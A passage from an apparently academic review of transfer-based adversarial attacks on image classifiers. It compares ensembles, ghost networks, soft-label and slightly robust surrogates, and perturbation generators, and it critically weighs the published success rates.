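A simpler possible explanation for the result is that transformers cope better when part of a picture is missing. Covering the areas that matter to a transformer and testing convolutional networks would help to distinguish the two explanations.

NAMEA takes ten steps. At each one it makes two copies of the current image and moves both of them 16 times. Each move uses one surrogate, picked in the same way as in SMER. It moves the first copy along the signs of that surrogate's gradient. On the second copy, it first covers the surrogate's most important area with random noise, then computes the gradient and moves the copy. After the last move, it combines the two gradients:

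$$g = g_{\text{plain}} + g_{\text{covered}} \odot (1 - M).$$

The mask $M$ is 1 in the covered area and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The covered copy therefore contributes only outside the area that mattered most. The attack then updates the real image with $g$ instead of the ordinary gradient. For the covered copy, NAMEA also scales up the gradients in the middle layers of convolutional networks and scales down those in the weakest channels of transformers.

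As written, the formula uses only the last of the 16 gradients from each copy in the update, and both of these gradients come from the same surrogate. The other surrogates influence the update through the position the copies have reached, much as they do when CWA takes turns on different networks.

Zou and colleagues tested NAMEA with ResNet-18, Inception-v3 and two small transformers as surrogates. The attacks were untargeted, with a budget of 8/255. Each cell gives the average success rate (%) on nine transformers, then on eight convolutional networks.

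| Basic attack | Plain ensemble | SMER | NAMEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 20.3 / 27.6 | 32.6 / 38.7 | 46.7 / 51.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 39.3 / 46.3 | 48.4 / 54.3 | 58.7 / 63.2 |
| MI-FGSM with random resizing | 50.0 / 63.5 | 72.1 / 78.5 | 77.5 / 83.7 |

NAMEA's lead over SMER on the transformers shrinks from 14 points to 5 as the basic attack improves. On six hybrids, which combine convolution with attention, NAMEA beat SMER by 48.3% to 38.7% with one basic attack and by 66.1% to 59.8% with another. Zou and colleagues report that NAMEA stayed ahead with larger ensembles and with other proportions of convolutional networks and transformers.

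Removing the covered copy lowered average success by about 9 points, and removing the plain one lowered it by about 7. Zou and colleagues also tried shuffling and rotating blocks of the second copy instead of covering part of it. This worked less well, so the gain depends partly on how the second copy is altered.

It made almost no difference, though, whether the second copy used the same surrogate as the first, another of the same kind, or one of the other kind. Covering the most important area may help mainly by making the attack spread its changes over more of the picture, which would work whether or not convolutional networks and transformers rely on complementary areas.

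NAMEA needs 0.91 seconds per example, compared with 0.03 for the plain ensemble and 0.70 for SMER. An attacker could use that time for more surrogates instead. Nobody has directly compared the two options here, but SEA's lead over SMER suggests that adding surrogates could well be the better choice.

### Same number, different networks

The choice of four surrogates can matter more than adding others to them. Two tests in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* each used a different fixed set of four, with the same basic attack, budget and number of steps. On the six victims common to both tests, success averaged 34% with one set and 67% with the other, a difference of about 33 points. The weaker set was probably three Inception-type networks and a ResNet, as in the paper's targeted test. Adding 16 networks to the stronger set, for a total of 20, raised the average to 91%, a gain of about 24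 points.

The difference between those two sets may be due more to the quality of the networks than to their variety. Another test in the paper comes closer to isolating variety by comparing examples built on four networks from one family with examples built on one network from each of four families. The averages below leave out two of the eight victims, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, because they were also surrogates in some of the ensembles. The remaining six are ViT-B, Swin-B and four defended networks, and the basic attack is MI-FGSM.

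| Surrogates | ViT-B | Swin-B | Average of six victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ResNets | 51.2 | 51.3 | 65.6 |
| Four VGGs | 45.4 | 43.8 | 55.2 |
| Four DenseNets | 58.3 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| Four DPNs | 55.0 | 54.8 | 67.4 |
| One from each family | 59.2 | 60.4 | 71.9 |
| Three of the mixed four | 51.9 | 53.1 | 65.5 |

The four surrogates from mixed families beat the average single-family ensemble by about 7 points, but the best one, the DenseNets, by only 2. An attacker who knew that DenseNets make good surrogates would gain little by mixing families, but mixing would spare other attackers the risk of choosing four VGGs.

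More surrogates help even when they all come from the same family. In each family, a fourth network added 4 to 6 points to the result from a fixed set of three. Three networks from mixed families did about as well as four from a single family, which averaged 64.5%, so in this test mixing families helped about as much as adding one network.

The test doesn't fully separate the two effects, because the mixed ensemble used particular networks from each family, such as VGG-11 and DenseNet-161, which may be better or worse surrogates than others in the same family. Repeating the test with many random ensembles of the same size would average out these differences.

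Using saved copies of the same network increases the number of surrogates but adds little variety. CSA, one of the attacks that Zou and colleagues compared with NAMEA, uses seven copies of each of its four surrogates, saved at different points in training, so it attacks 28 networks with only four designs. With MI-FGSM, it succeeded on 50.5% of attempts on the transformers and 55.0% on the convolutional networks, 1 to 2 points above SMER with four networks. When random resizing was added, it fell 10 to 12 points behind SMER. The methods differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of number, but the 24 extra near-copies weren't enough to make up for a weaker procedure. Producing the copies also took about 70 hours of training for each of the four surrogates.

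Variety has the largest effect when the added network is of the same kind as the victim. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* started with a ResNet, a DenseNet and a VGG, then added a fourth surrogate that was either a convolutional network or a transformer. Two of the victims, DeiT-B and PiT-B, are transformers, and the other two are convolutional.

| Fourth surrogate | MobileNet-v2 | DPN-131 | DeiT-B | PiT-B |
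|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 94.7 | 58.8 | 66.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 97.2 | 97.5 | 63.7 | 69.9 |
| DenseNet-201 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 66.9 | 73.8 |
| ViT-B | 97.1 | 95.9 | 84.4 | 77.9 |
| CaiT-S (a transformer) | 96.8 | 96.1 | 93.8 | 84.0 |

On DeiT-B, adding a fourth convolutional network gained 5 to 8 points, while adding a transformer in its place gained 26 to 35. The transformer's gain is about as large as the gain from 16 extra convolutional networks on ViT-B in the earlier test. The last four rows all use the same number of surrogates, so the difference must come from which network the attacker added.

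But this measures the surrogates' resemblance to the victim as much as their variety. CaiT and DeiT come from largely the same team, which may be why CaiT-S helped so much more on DeiT-B than ViT-B did. An ensemble of four transformers might have fooled DeiT-B more often still, though it would have been less varied. Mixing the two kinds of network is useful in the zero-knowledge setting because the attacker doesn't know which kind the victim is. On the convolutional victims, adding a transformer instead of another convolutional network lowered success by less than 2 points.

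## Can the surrogate networks be trained so that attacks on them transfer better?

Every extra surrogate adds computation to each attack step. An attacker can instead prepare a single network so that attacks on it alone transfer well. This surrogate doesn't have to be a good classifier, so the attacker can stop its training early, disturb its layers or give it unusual labels if this makes its gradients more useful against other networks.

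### Stopping training early

Miller and Vosoughi saved a copy of each surrogate after every epoch (one pass through the training pictures), built adversarial examples on every second copy, and tested them on separately trained victims. They used MI-FGSM with a ResNet-18 surrogate on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%. GoogLeNet's accuracy was 26.64% on examples from the fully trained surrogate and 5.62% on examples from the best earlier copy. The other four victims' accuracy fell from between 15% and 19% to between 2% and 3%.

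On ImageNet the gains were smaller and depended on the surrogate. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, stopping its training early lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy under attack from 30.7% to 18.2%. With ResNet-18, it lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy from 24.1% to 18.3%. With MobileNet-v2, stopping early made almost no difference. GoogLeNet's accuracy went from 34.3% to 33.6%, and the accuracy of DenseNet-121, here a target, rose from 29.6% to 31.5%.

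Miller and Vosoughi offer two explanations. One is that an undertrained network's gradients are more similar to those of other networks. This can't fully explain the effect, because in many cases the similarity stayed high in later epochs while transfer got worse. The other is that the surrogate's loss surface is less curved at the best stopping point than at the end of training, so an attack meets fewer small peaks that other networks don't share.

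Momentum helps an attack get past such peaks, so it can be used to test the second explanation. On the fully trained ResNet-18, examples built without momentum left GoogLeNet with an accuracy of 35.4%, compared with 26.6% for those built with it. On the undertrained copy, momentum made almost no difference (5.61% without it and 5.62% with it), which suggests that few such peaks remained. MobileNet-v2, the surrogate that gained least, was also the only one whose curvature did not dip at the intermediate epochs.

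"Undertrained" may be slightly misleading, since the best stopping point depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Miller and Vosoughi cut the rate tenfold at epochs 30 and 60, and the best copies came shortly after a cut. When they raised and lowered the rate in cycles, transfer rose and fell with it. They suggest that a cut lets the network settle into a better solution before it starts to overfit. The effect was weaker with Adam, which adjusts the step for each parameter.

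They present the method as an alternative to ensembles, which they call computationally demanding, but they did not test an ensemble. All their victim networks were convolutional. The results show that a fully trained network is often a poor choice of single surrogate, but not that one surrogate can replace several.

### Ghost networks

*Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2018) turns one trained network into many by randomly perturbing it. The perturbed versions are called ghost networks, and the attacker doesn't have to train or store them separately.

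In Inception networks, they apply dropout throughout, which sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero. If $x_l$ holds the values entering layer $l$ and $f_l$ is what the layer computes, the ghost computes

$$x_{l+1} = f_l\!\left(\frac{r_l \odot x_l}{1-\Lambda}\right),$$

where each entry of $r_l$ is 0 with probability $\Lambda$ and 1 otherwise. Dividing by $1-\Lambda$ keeps the average input to the layer unchanged. Residual networks such as ResNets are built from blocks that add a correction, $F_l(x_l)$, to their own input. There, the ghost rescales the input by a random factor:

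$$x_{l+1} = \lambda_l\, x_l + F_l(x_l), \qquad \lambda_l \text{ uniform between } 1-\Lambda \text{ and } 1+\Lambda.$$

Li and colleagues set $\Lambda$ for each network so that its accuracy fell by about 10%. For Inception-v3, they dropped only 0.6% of the values, because small disturbances build up from layer to layer. For ResNet-50, $\Lambda$ was 0.22.

The attack then uses a new ghost at every step, so a ten-step attack uses ten ghosts but computes only as many gradients as an ordinary ten-step attack on one network. This is like drawing surrogates from a pool at each step, except that the whole pool comes from one network.

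Li and colleagues used MI-FGSM with a budget of 8/255 and nine networks, six ordinary and three adversarially trained. The table shows the average success rate (%) on the eight networks other than the surrogate. The last column gives the average on the same eight for an ensemble without ghosts. This ensemble contains the other five ordinary networks when the victim is ordinary, and all six when the victim is adversarially trained.

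| Surrogate | As trained | One new ghost per step | Ten new ghosts per step | Plain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.4 | 39.4 | 50.6 | 54.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 31.3 | 40.1 | 51.4 | 54.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 29.6 | 38.0 | 64.9 | 54.3 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 20.0 | 26.8 | 33.3 | 55.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 13.7 | 17.6 | 28.3 | 54.9 |
| Inception-v4 | 18.4 | 22.4 | 37.4 | 55.6 |

Ghosts help every surrogate, and using one ghost per step adds almost no computation. But in five of the six rows, a single network with 100 ghosts still does worse than the ensemble, and much worse in the three Inception rows. The single network also needs ten gradients per step, while the ensemble needs five or six. ResNet-152 is the exception, but replacing its ten fixed ghosts with ten new ones per step raised its success rate by an oddly large 23 points, compared with 6 for ResNet-50 and 8 for ResNet-101,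 and the paper doesn't explain why.

Li and colleagues conclude that the number of networks matters more than training them separately. Attacks on an ensemble of three ResNet-50s succeeded 46.8% of the time on average, while attacks on one ResNet-50 with 30 ghosts took the same computation and averaged 52.5%. Both averages include a surrogate among the victims, so the success rates on unknown networks are lower, but the ranking probably stands. Using ghosts of all three ResNet-50s raised the average only to 54.3%. So randomly disturbing one network can largely replace training several of the same design, but these results don't show that it can replace using different designs.

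Adding ghosts also improves an ensemble. Using ghosts of every surrogate in the plain ensemble raised its average success rate over all nine victims from 56.8% to 65.2%. Li and colleagues also rebuilt the attack that had won the 2017 competition and added ghosts to it. Its success rate against that competition's three best defenses rose from 33.6% to 39.6%.

*ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) applies a similar idea to vision transformers. It makes altered versions of each surrogate by dropping some attention heads (the parallel units that compare image patches), rescaling attention scores and mixing features in the other layers. It searches for settings that help the attack, whereas Li and colleagues choose the strength of the disturbance based on the loss of accuracy. The attacker then combines the altered versions of several transformers, so the method strengthens an ensemble instead of replacing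 it.

### Snapshots and Bayesian fine-tuning

Ghost networks disturb a network's internal values, whereas LGV (short for "large geometric vicinity") varies its parameters. The attacker continues training a trained network at a high learning rate and saves copies along the way. The high rate stops the network from settling, so the copies' parameters spread over a wide region in which the network still classifies reasonably well. The attack then uses the copies in turn, typically one per step.

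This takes some extra training, though much less than training a set of networks from scratch. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, compared LGV with eight other attacks. When all nine used ordinary surrogates against ordinary CIFAR-10 victims, LGV caused the most errors, at 98.4%. On ImageNet it came fifth, at 63.1%.

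MBA, the "more Bayesian" attack, treats the surrogate's parameters as uncertain. Instead of a single set of parameters $\theta$, the attacker works with a normal distribution around a mean and fine-tunes the network so that parameters drawn from it still classify well. At each step, the attack draws $M$ sets and raises their average loss:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} J(x^{adv}, y;\, \theta_k), \qquad \theta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(\bar\theta, \Sigma).$$

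This is the ordinary ensemble loss with parameter draws in place of separate networks. The draws all share one architecture and usually one set of training images, so they can't cover weaknesses specific to other architectures.

### Soft labels

The labels used to train a surrogate also affect transfer. Ordinary training uses one-hot labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. These labels omit what a picture has in common with other classes. For example, a photograph of a papillon, a small spaniel, shares features with other dogs and may also contain a cushion or a car. A soft label is the full set of probabilities that an already trained network, the teacher, gives for the picture. Training a second network on soft labels is called distillation.

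One way to imitate an ensemble is to distil several teachers into one surrogate. Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022), in *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, describe an earlier method of this type, which trains the surrogate on the label

$$\tilde y = \frac{\beta}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i(x) + (1-\beta)\, e_y.$$

Here $p_i(x)$ are the probabilities from teacher $i$, $M$ is the number of teachers, $e_y$ is the one-hot label, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the teachers' average probabilities and the label. The surrogate is trained to match the average output of its teachers, but the attack computes only one gradient per step.

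Yang and colleagues found that a single teacher is enough to improve transfer, even one with the same architecture as the surrogate. In their tests with one teacher, the success rate rose with $\beta$ and was highest at $\beta = 1$, which removes the one-hot label. Resemblance to an ensemble can't explain this, because there was only one teacher. Yang and colleagues credit the extra information in the soft labels. They didn't test several teachers, so a surrogate trained on the average of several might be better still.

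A teacher usually gives one class nearly all the probability on pictures it was trained on, so its soft labels are nearly one-hot. Yang and colleagues therefore use CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another, so that the teacher has ambiguous pictures to label. On CIFAR-10, single-step examples built on an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled DenseNet-121 73.0% of the time. Soft labels alone raised this to 74.1%, and soft labels with CutMix raised it to 90.7%.

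On ImageNet, CutMix without a teacher made attacks transfer less well. Standard CutMix labels a mixed picture by the share of its area that each original covers. With these labels, the average success rate of attacks made on ResNet-18 fell from 60.4% to 52.0% over nine victims. When a ResNet-18 teacher labelled the mixed pictures instead, the rate rose to 78.3%.

The choice of teacher affects how well attacks transfer, too. The table shows average success rates (%) on the same nine victims for a strong basic attack that also transforms the image, run for ten steps with a budget of 16/255.

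| Surrogate | One-hot labels | ResNet-18 as teacher | DenseNet-121 as teacher | MobileNet-v2 as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 60.4 | 78.3 | 71.9 | 81.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 60.0 | 90.2 | 79.6 | 87.6 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 50.9 | 72.2 | 59.6 | 60.8 |

DenseNet-121 was the worst teacher for all three surrogates, including itself, although it's the most accurate classifier of the three. Yang and colleagues consider it an open question what makes a good teacher. But the best teacher for each surrogate was the same on all nine victims, so an attacker without access to the victim could probably still find it by testing on a held-out network.

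These gains are large, and the attack itself takes the same amount of computation as before. But of the nine victims, three are Inception-type networks, six are defended systems, and none is a vision transformer. Yang and colleagues also didn't compare their surrogate with an ensemble attack.

### Fitting the distribution of the pictures

DRA, the distribution-relevant attack, starts from a different idea of what all classifiers share. If an attacker moves a picture into a region where pictures of its class hardly ever occur, most networks should stop recognizing it, whatever their design. The direction to avoid is the gradient of $\log p(x \mid y)$, where $p(x \mid y)$ is the probability density of pictures $x$ within class $y$. An ordinary classifier's gradient is different, since by Bayes' rule

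$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x).$$

The subtraction removes whatever makes a picture likely in general and leaves only what separates one class from the others. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its own gradient, $s(x) = \nabla_x \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, matches the first term on the right alone.

Nobody knows that density for photographs, but the attacker doesn't need it. Integration by parts turns the average squared difference between $s(x)$ and the true gradient into

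$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s(x)\rVert^2 + 2\,\nabla_x \cdot s(x)\big] + \text{constant},$$

where the average runs over pictures of the class. The attacker can estimate this from labelled pictures and the surrogate's own derivatives. During fine-tuning, they minimize it together with the ordinary classification loss. Afterwards, a standard attack that raises the surrogate's loss also pushes the picture away from its class as a whole.

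The method depends on the attacker having pictures distributed like the ones the victim handles. That assumption is reasonable in most ImageNet tests, where the surrogate and the victim share their training data, but it may not hold for a private system.

### Slightly robust surrogates

Adversarial training also changes which features a network relies on. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested whether this makes a network a better surrogate for targeted attacks. They used ResNet-50s trained to resist perturbations of different sizes, measured by $L_2$ length (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes). With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.1 spread evenly over a 224×224 picture changes each value by only about 0.07 on the 0 to 255 scale.

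The attacks ran for 300 steps with a budget of 16/255 and raised the target label's logit directly. The table gives the percentage of examples that received the target label, for an ordinary surrogate and for surrogates trained to resist perturbations of length 0.1 and 1.

| Victim | Ordinary | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
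| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

A level of 0.1 was about the best for the first four victims, which are convolutional. The two transformers were easier to fool with a somewhat more robust surrogate, and an ordinary ResNet-50 was almost useless against either. CLIP is the hardest case, since its developers trained it to match pictures with captions rather than to sort them into ImageNet's categories.

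Springer and colleagues also altered pictures so that the surrogate's layer just before the output responded to each much as it did to a different picture. They then measured how similar the two responses were in other networks. For ViT, the average cosine similarity was 0.07 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.21 with one trained at 0.5 and 0.09 with one trained at 5. This suggests that a slightly robust network shares more features with other networks, and that a very robust one stops using some of the features that ordinary networks use.

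Against victims that were themselves adversarially trained, examples from ordinary surrogates did not transfer, and success increased with the surrogate's robustness.

A slightly robust network takes roughly ten times as long to train as an ordinary one, but the attacker can then use its soft labels to train another network. Yang and colleagues used a slightly robust ResNet-18 as the teacher for another ResNet-18. This raised the targeted success rate on Inception-v3 from 46.2% to 63.1% and required about one more ordinary training run. Springer and colleagues expected an ensemble of slightly robust networks to do better than one, but they didn't test it.

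### The dispute over robust surrogates

Two later studies appear to disagree about whether robustness helps. *Defense That Attacks* used four small networks as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. Fenaux and colleagues tested 181 networks, most of them as victims, and took the defended ones from RobustBench, a public collection. Both studies used untargeted attacks. The table shows the victims' average accuracy (%) on ImageNet, so lower numbers mean better transfer. The defended surrogate in the last column is the moderately robust one.

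| Surrogate | Victim | *Defense That Attacks* | Fenaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Ordinary | 78.3 | 75.8 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 32.9 | 42.6 |
| Defended | Ordinary | 26.6 | 67.6 |
| No attack | Defended | 64.3 | 71.7 |
| Ordinary | Defended | 48.1 | 70.0 |
| Defended | Defended | 13.2 | 67.4 |

The studies agree that defended surrogates work better against defended victims, though by very different amounts. Against ordinary victims, defended surrogates are somewhat better in *Defense That Attacks* but far worse in Fenaux and colleagues' study.

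Fenaux and colleagues report that a surrogate's robustness doesn't consistently correlate with transfer. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by robustness, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking and used these ten as surrogates to attack other defended networks. Their finding doesn't contradict *Defense That Attacks*, which compares defended surrogates with undefended ones, because they compared defended surrogates only with each other.

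The test is also weak. Across the nine attacks, the correlations ranged from $-0.5$ to $0.5$. With only ten surrogates, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about $-0.2$ to $0.9$. The ten networks also differ in design and training method, which makes the effect of robustness hard to isolate. Springer and colleagues isolated it much better by varying robustness within a single architecture, and they found that it mattered a great deal.

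The results for ordinary victims probably conflict because the perturbations differed in size. *Defense That Attacks* trained its networks to resist changes of up to 2/255 and then attacked with 16/255, eight times as much. Fenaux and colleagues attacked with 4/255 on ImageNet, the size of change that RobustBench uses to test its defended networks. An attack confined to changes that its surrogate can resist has trouble fooling even the surrogate. For example, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 in *Defense That Attacks* classified 63.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, 33.3% under a direct attack of 2/255 and only 8.1% under one of 5/255.

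The strength of the training may matter too. Springer and colleagues found that slightly robust surrogates improve attacks on ordinary victims but very robust ones weaken them, and the RobustBench networks were built to be as robust as possible. A result with LGV also suggests that too much robustness hurts. On CIFAR-10, most attacks using the most robust surrogate caused ordinary victims to make errors on at most 33% of the pictures, while LGV caused errors on 95%. Fenaux and colleagues think that LGV's extra training, which includes no adversarial examples, reduces the surrogate's robustness.

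*Defense That Attacks* also has a confounding factor. Its team used pretrained ordinary networks from a public library but trained the defended networks themselves, without data augmentation for the convolutional ones. If the library's networks were trained with more augmentation, that alone could have made them worse surrogates, as CutMix did in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

The surrogate's architecture mattered as much as adversarial training in that study. Examples from an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 reduced the average accuracy of ordinary victims to 22.8%, lower than examples from the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 (23.6%), MobileNet-v2 (28.2%) or small vision transformer (34.9%). Adversarial training improved the surrogate in 27 of the 32 pairings with ordinary victims, and most of the exceptions were pairs of closely related networks, such as two EfficientNets.

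In the zero-knowledge setting, the attacker doesn't know whether the victim is defended, so they can't choose a surrogate to match it. A slightly robust surrogate is a reasonable compromise if the budget is large. With a small budget, Fenaux and colleagues' results favour using both ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates, as Zheng and colleagues do in their ensemble.

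## Can one train a network that produces transferable perturbations?

Even with a specially trained surrogate, the attacker has to run a new optimization for every picture. They can avoid this by first training a generator, a separate network that takes in a picture and outputs an adversarial version of it. The attacker needs the surrogates only during training.

### From one picture to many

For an untargeted attack that averages the losses of $K$ surrogates, the two approaches solve

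$$\max_{x'}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} J_k(x', y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} J_k\big(G_\theta(x), y\big)\Big].$$

On the left, the attacker adjusts the pixels of one picture, while on the right they adjust the weights $\theta$ of the generator $G$ and average the loss over many training pictures. In both cases, they keep the result within the perturbation budget.

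At each training step, the attacker passes a batch of pictures through the generator, clips the output to the budget, and computes the ensemble loss on the surrogates. The attacker then backpropagates the loss through the surrogates and updates only the generator's weights. After training, altering a new picture takes a single pass through the generator.

Training a generator saves computation only if the attacker has many pictures to alter. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained each generator with one pass through about 1.2 million ImageNet pictures. At one gradient per picture, that takes as many gradients as ten-step attacks on 120,000 pictures, ignoring the generator's own computation.

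An image-by-image attack computes gradients on the picture it alters, so it only has to generalize from the surrogates to the victim. A generator must also generalize from its training pictures to new ones. More training pictures help with this, but the generator can still transfer poorly to the victim. One of Zhang and colleagues' generators, trained on the full collection but against DenseNet-169 alone, cut VGG-16's accuracy to 4.8% but Inception-v3's only to 38.6%.

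### Universal perturbations

The simplest case is a universal perturbation, a single pattern $\delta$ that the attacker adds to every picture:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} J_k(x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

This amounts to a generator that ignores its input. The attacker trains the pattern in the same loop, updating $\delta$ instead of the generator's weights, and can then apply it without running any network.

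A universal perturbation has to work on thousands of pictures, so it can't rely on the details of any one of them. It can still rely on a quirk of the surrogates, so the reason for using several still applies. On the training pictures, the best universal perturbation can't beat the best sufficiently flexible generator, because such a generator could always learn to add the same pattern to every picture. Generative Adversarial Perturbations (GAP), a 2018 method that Zhang and colleagues cite, trains networks to produce either universal or image-specific perturbations.

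### Victims with a different task

In *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (BIA), the victim does a different job from the surrogates, such as telling 200 kinds of bird apart. The attacker has only ImageNet and networks trained on it. A loss based on ImageNet's labels could tie the generator to those labels, so BIA attacks an internal layer instead. If $f^L(x)$ is the surrogate's response to picture $x$ at layer $L$, training minimizes

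$$\cos\big(f^L(G_\theta(x)),\; f^L(x)\big),$$

which makes the surrogate's response to the altered picture as unlike its response to the original as possible. Zhang and colleagues found that early and middle layers work better for victims with other tasks, and deeper layers for other ImageNet networks.

Their results allow a rough comparison of the generator and the internal loss. The table shows the average accuracy (%) of nine networks that classify birds, cars or aircraft, after attacks built on DenseNet-169 with a budget of 10/255. Without an attack, the average was 90.9%.

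| | Loss on the output | Loss on internal features |
|---|---|---|
| Image by image | 68.1 | 48.7 |
| Generator | 61.9 | 29.2 |

The cells are different published methods that also differ in other ways, but the internal loss seems to matter at least as much as the generator. On ImageNet itself, the plain generator had no advantage. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, it reduced the average accuracy of six other ImageNet networks to 13.0%, compared with 12.5% for a 100-step MI-FGSM attack with random resizing. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the figures were 28.7% and 21.1%.

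A variant called random normalization randomly shifts and rescales the pixel values during training, and it lowered the generator's figures to 7.9% and 20.6%. But Zhang and colleagues chose its parameters partly by their effect on the victim networks, which the zero-knowledge setting does not allow.

They also tested whether using several surrogates helps. They trained the plain generator against VGG-16 alone and against VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 together. The table gives the victims' accuracy (%), so lower is better for the attacker, and includes their separate results for DenseNet-169 alone.

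| Victim's task | No attack | VGG-16 | DenseNet-169 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 57.4 | 72.0 | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3 | 22.5 | 39.0 | 21.7 |
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 77.6 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 68.9 |
| SVHN (photographed digits) | 96.0 | 90.4 | 86.1 | 85.9 |
| Birds | 86.8 | 53.0 | 29.3 | 29.2 |
| Cars | 93.4 | 69.9 | 44.5 | 46.5 |
| Aircraft | 92.1 | 60.3 | 27.8 | 36.9 |

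The ensemble lowers accuracy by 23 to 24 points more than VGG-16 alone on birds, cars and aircraft, but by less than a point more on CIFAR-100 and STL-10. With random normalization, the ensemble did worse on CIFAR-100, leaving accuracy at 22.4%, compared with 20.8% for VGG-16 alone. The VGG-16 figure came from a lucky run, but the average of five repeats, 21.5%, is still lower than the ensemble's figure.

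The large gains on the last three tasks come mostly from VGG-16 being a poor surrogate for those victims. DenseNet-169 alone does as well as the ensemble on birds and better on cars and aircraft. It is much worse on the two CIFAR collections, where VGG-16 is good. So the ensemble roughly matches the better of these two networks on every task except aircraft. This helps an attacker who can't tell in advance which surrogate suits the victim, but the benefit is smaller than the comparison with VGG-16 suggests.

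### Surrogates trained to disagree

Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, train the surrogates along with the generator. (This is a different team from the Zhao and colleagues of 2020.) Their method, M3D, starts from a bound. Let $d(h, h')$ be the average disagreement between two classifiers on the adversarial examples, $\hat d$ its estimate from a sample, and $t$ a classifier that gives every picture the target label. For a victim $h_b$ and any surrogate $h_s$, with high probability,

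$$d(h_b, t) \;\le\; \hat d(h_s, t) \;+\; \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \hat d(h, h') \;+\; \Omega.$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all classifiers that do well on the task, and $\Omega$ accounts for the limited number of pictures. The proof uses the triangle inequality. The victim's distance from the target is at most the surrogate's distance from the target plus the distance between surrogate and victim. The distance between surrogate and victim is at most the largest distance between any two members of $\mathcal{H}$.

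The bound probably guarantees very little. A network can label ordinary pictures well and altered ones almost arbitrarily, so $\mathcal{H}$ should contain pairs of networks that disagree on nearly every adversarial example. M3D also estimates the middle term with just two networks of the same architecture. These can reveal only part of the disagreement within $\mathcal{H}$, and reducing that part need not reduce the bound.

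As a training method, the idea makes more sense. M3D starts with two pretrained surrogates, $D_1$ and $D_2$, which the paper calls discriminators, and uses three losses:

- $L_a$ is the cross-entropy of both networks for the target label on the altered pictures.
- $L_d$ is the sum of absolute differences between their outputs on the altered pictures.
- $L_c$ is their ordinary classification loss on unaltered pictures.

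For each batch, the attacker first updates the generator to lower $L_a + L_d$, then updates the two surrogates to lower $L_c - L_d$. This trains the surrogates to remain good classifiers while disagreeing as much as possible about the generator's output. If both already give the target label, they can only disagree if at least one becomes less confident in it. The generator then has to find a perturbation that works on that one too, so it can't rely on the quirks of two fixed networks.

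Zhao and colleagues trained generators in three ways to separate this effect from the effect of just having two surrogates. All three used ResNet-50 surrogates and a budget of 16/255. The table shows how often (%) each victim gave the target label.

| Victim | One fixed surrogate | Two, trained without $L_d$ | Two, trained to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 71.3 | 76.9 | 92.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.7 | 85.1 | 94.4 |
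| ResNet-152 | 78.4 | 79.5 | 93.9 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 80.2 | 93.9 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylized pictures | 24.2 | 31.5 | 65.4 |

A second surrogate of the same design adds 1 to 7 points, and the disagreement adds another 9 to 34. This is good evidence for the training method, though every victim network is convolutional. Part of the gain may come from robustness. Surrogates that keep moving away from the target label on altered pictures may become slightly resistant to such alterations, and Springer and colleagues found that slightly robust surrogates are much better for targeted attacks.

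The paper's comparison with image-by-image attacks is less convincing, because it copies weak results from earlier work. In those results, MI-FGSM on a ResNet-50 succeeds against DenseNet-121 only 3.4% of the time. Springer and colleagues' 300-step attack on the target logit succeeded 77.9% of the time with the same kind of surrogate and the same budget. The images and targets differ, but a generator trained on one fixed surrogate, which succeeds 81.7% of the time, may be little better than a long attack on each image.

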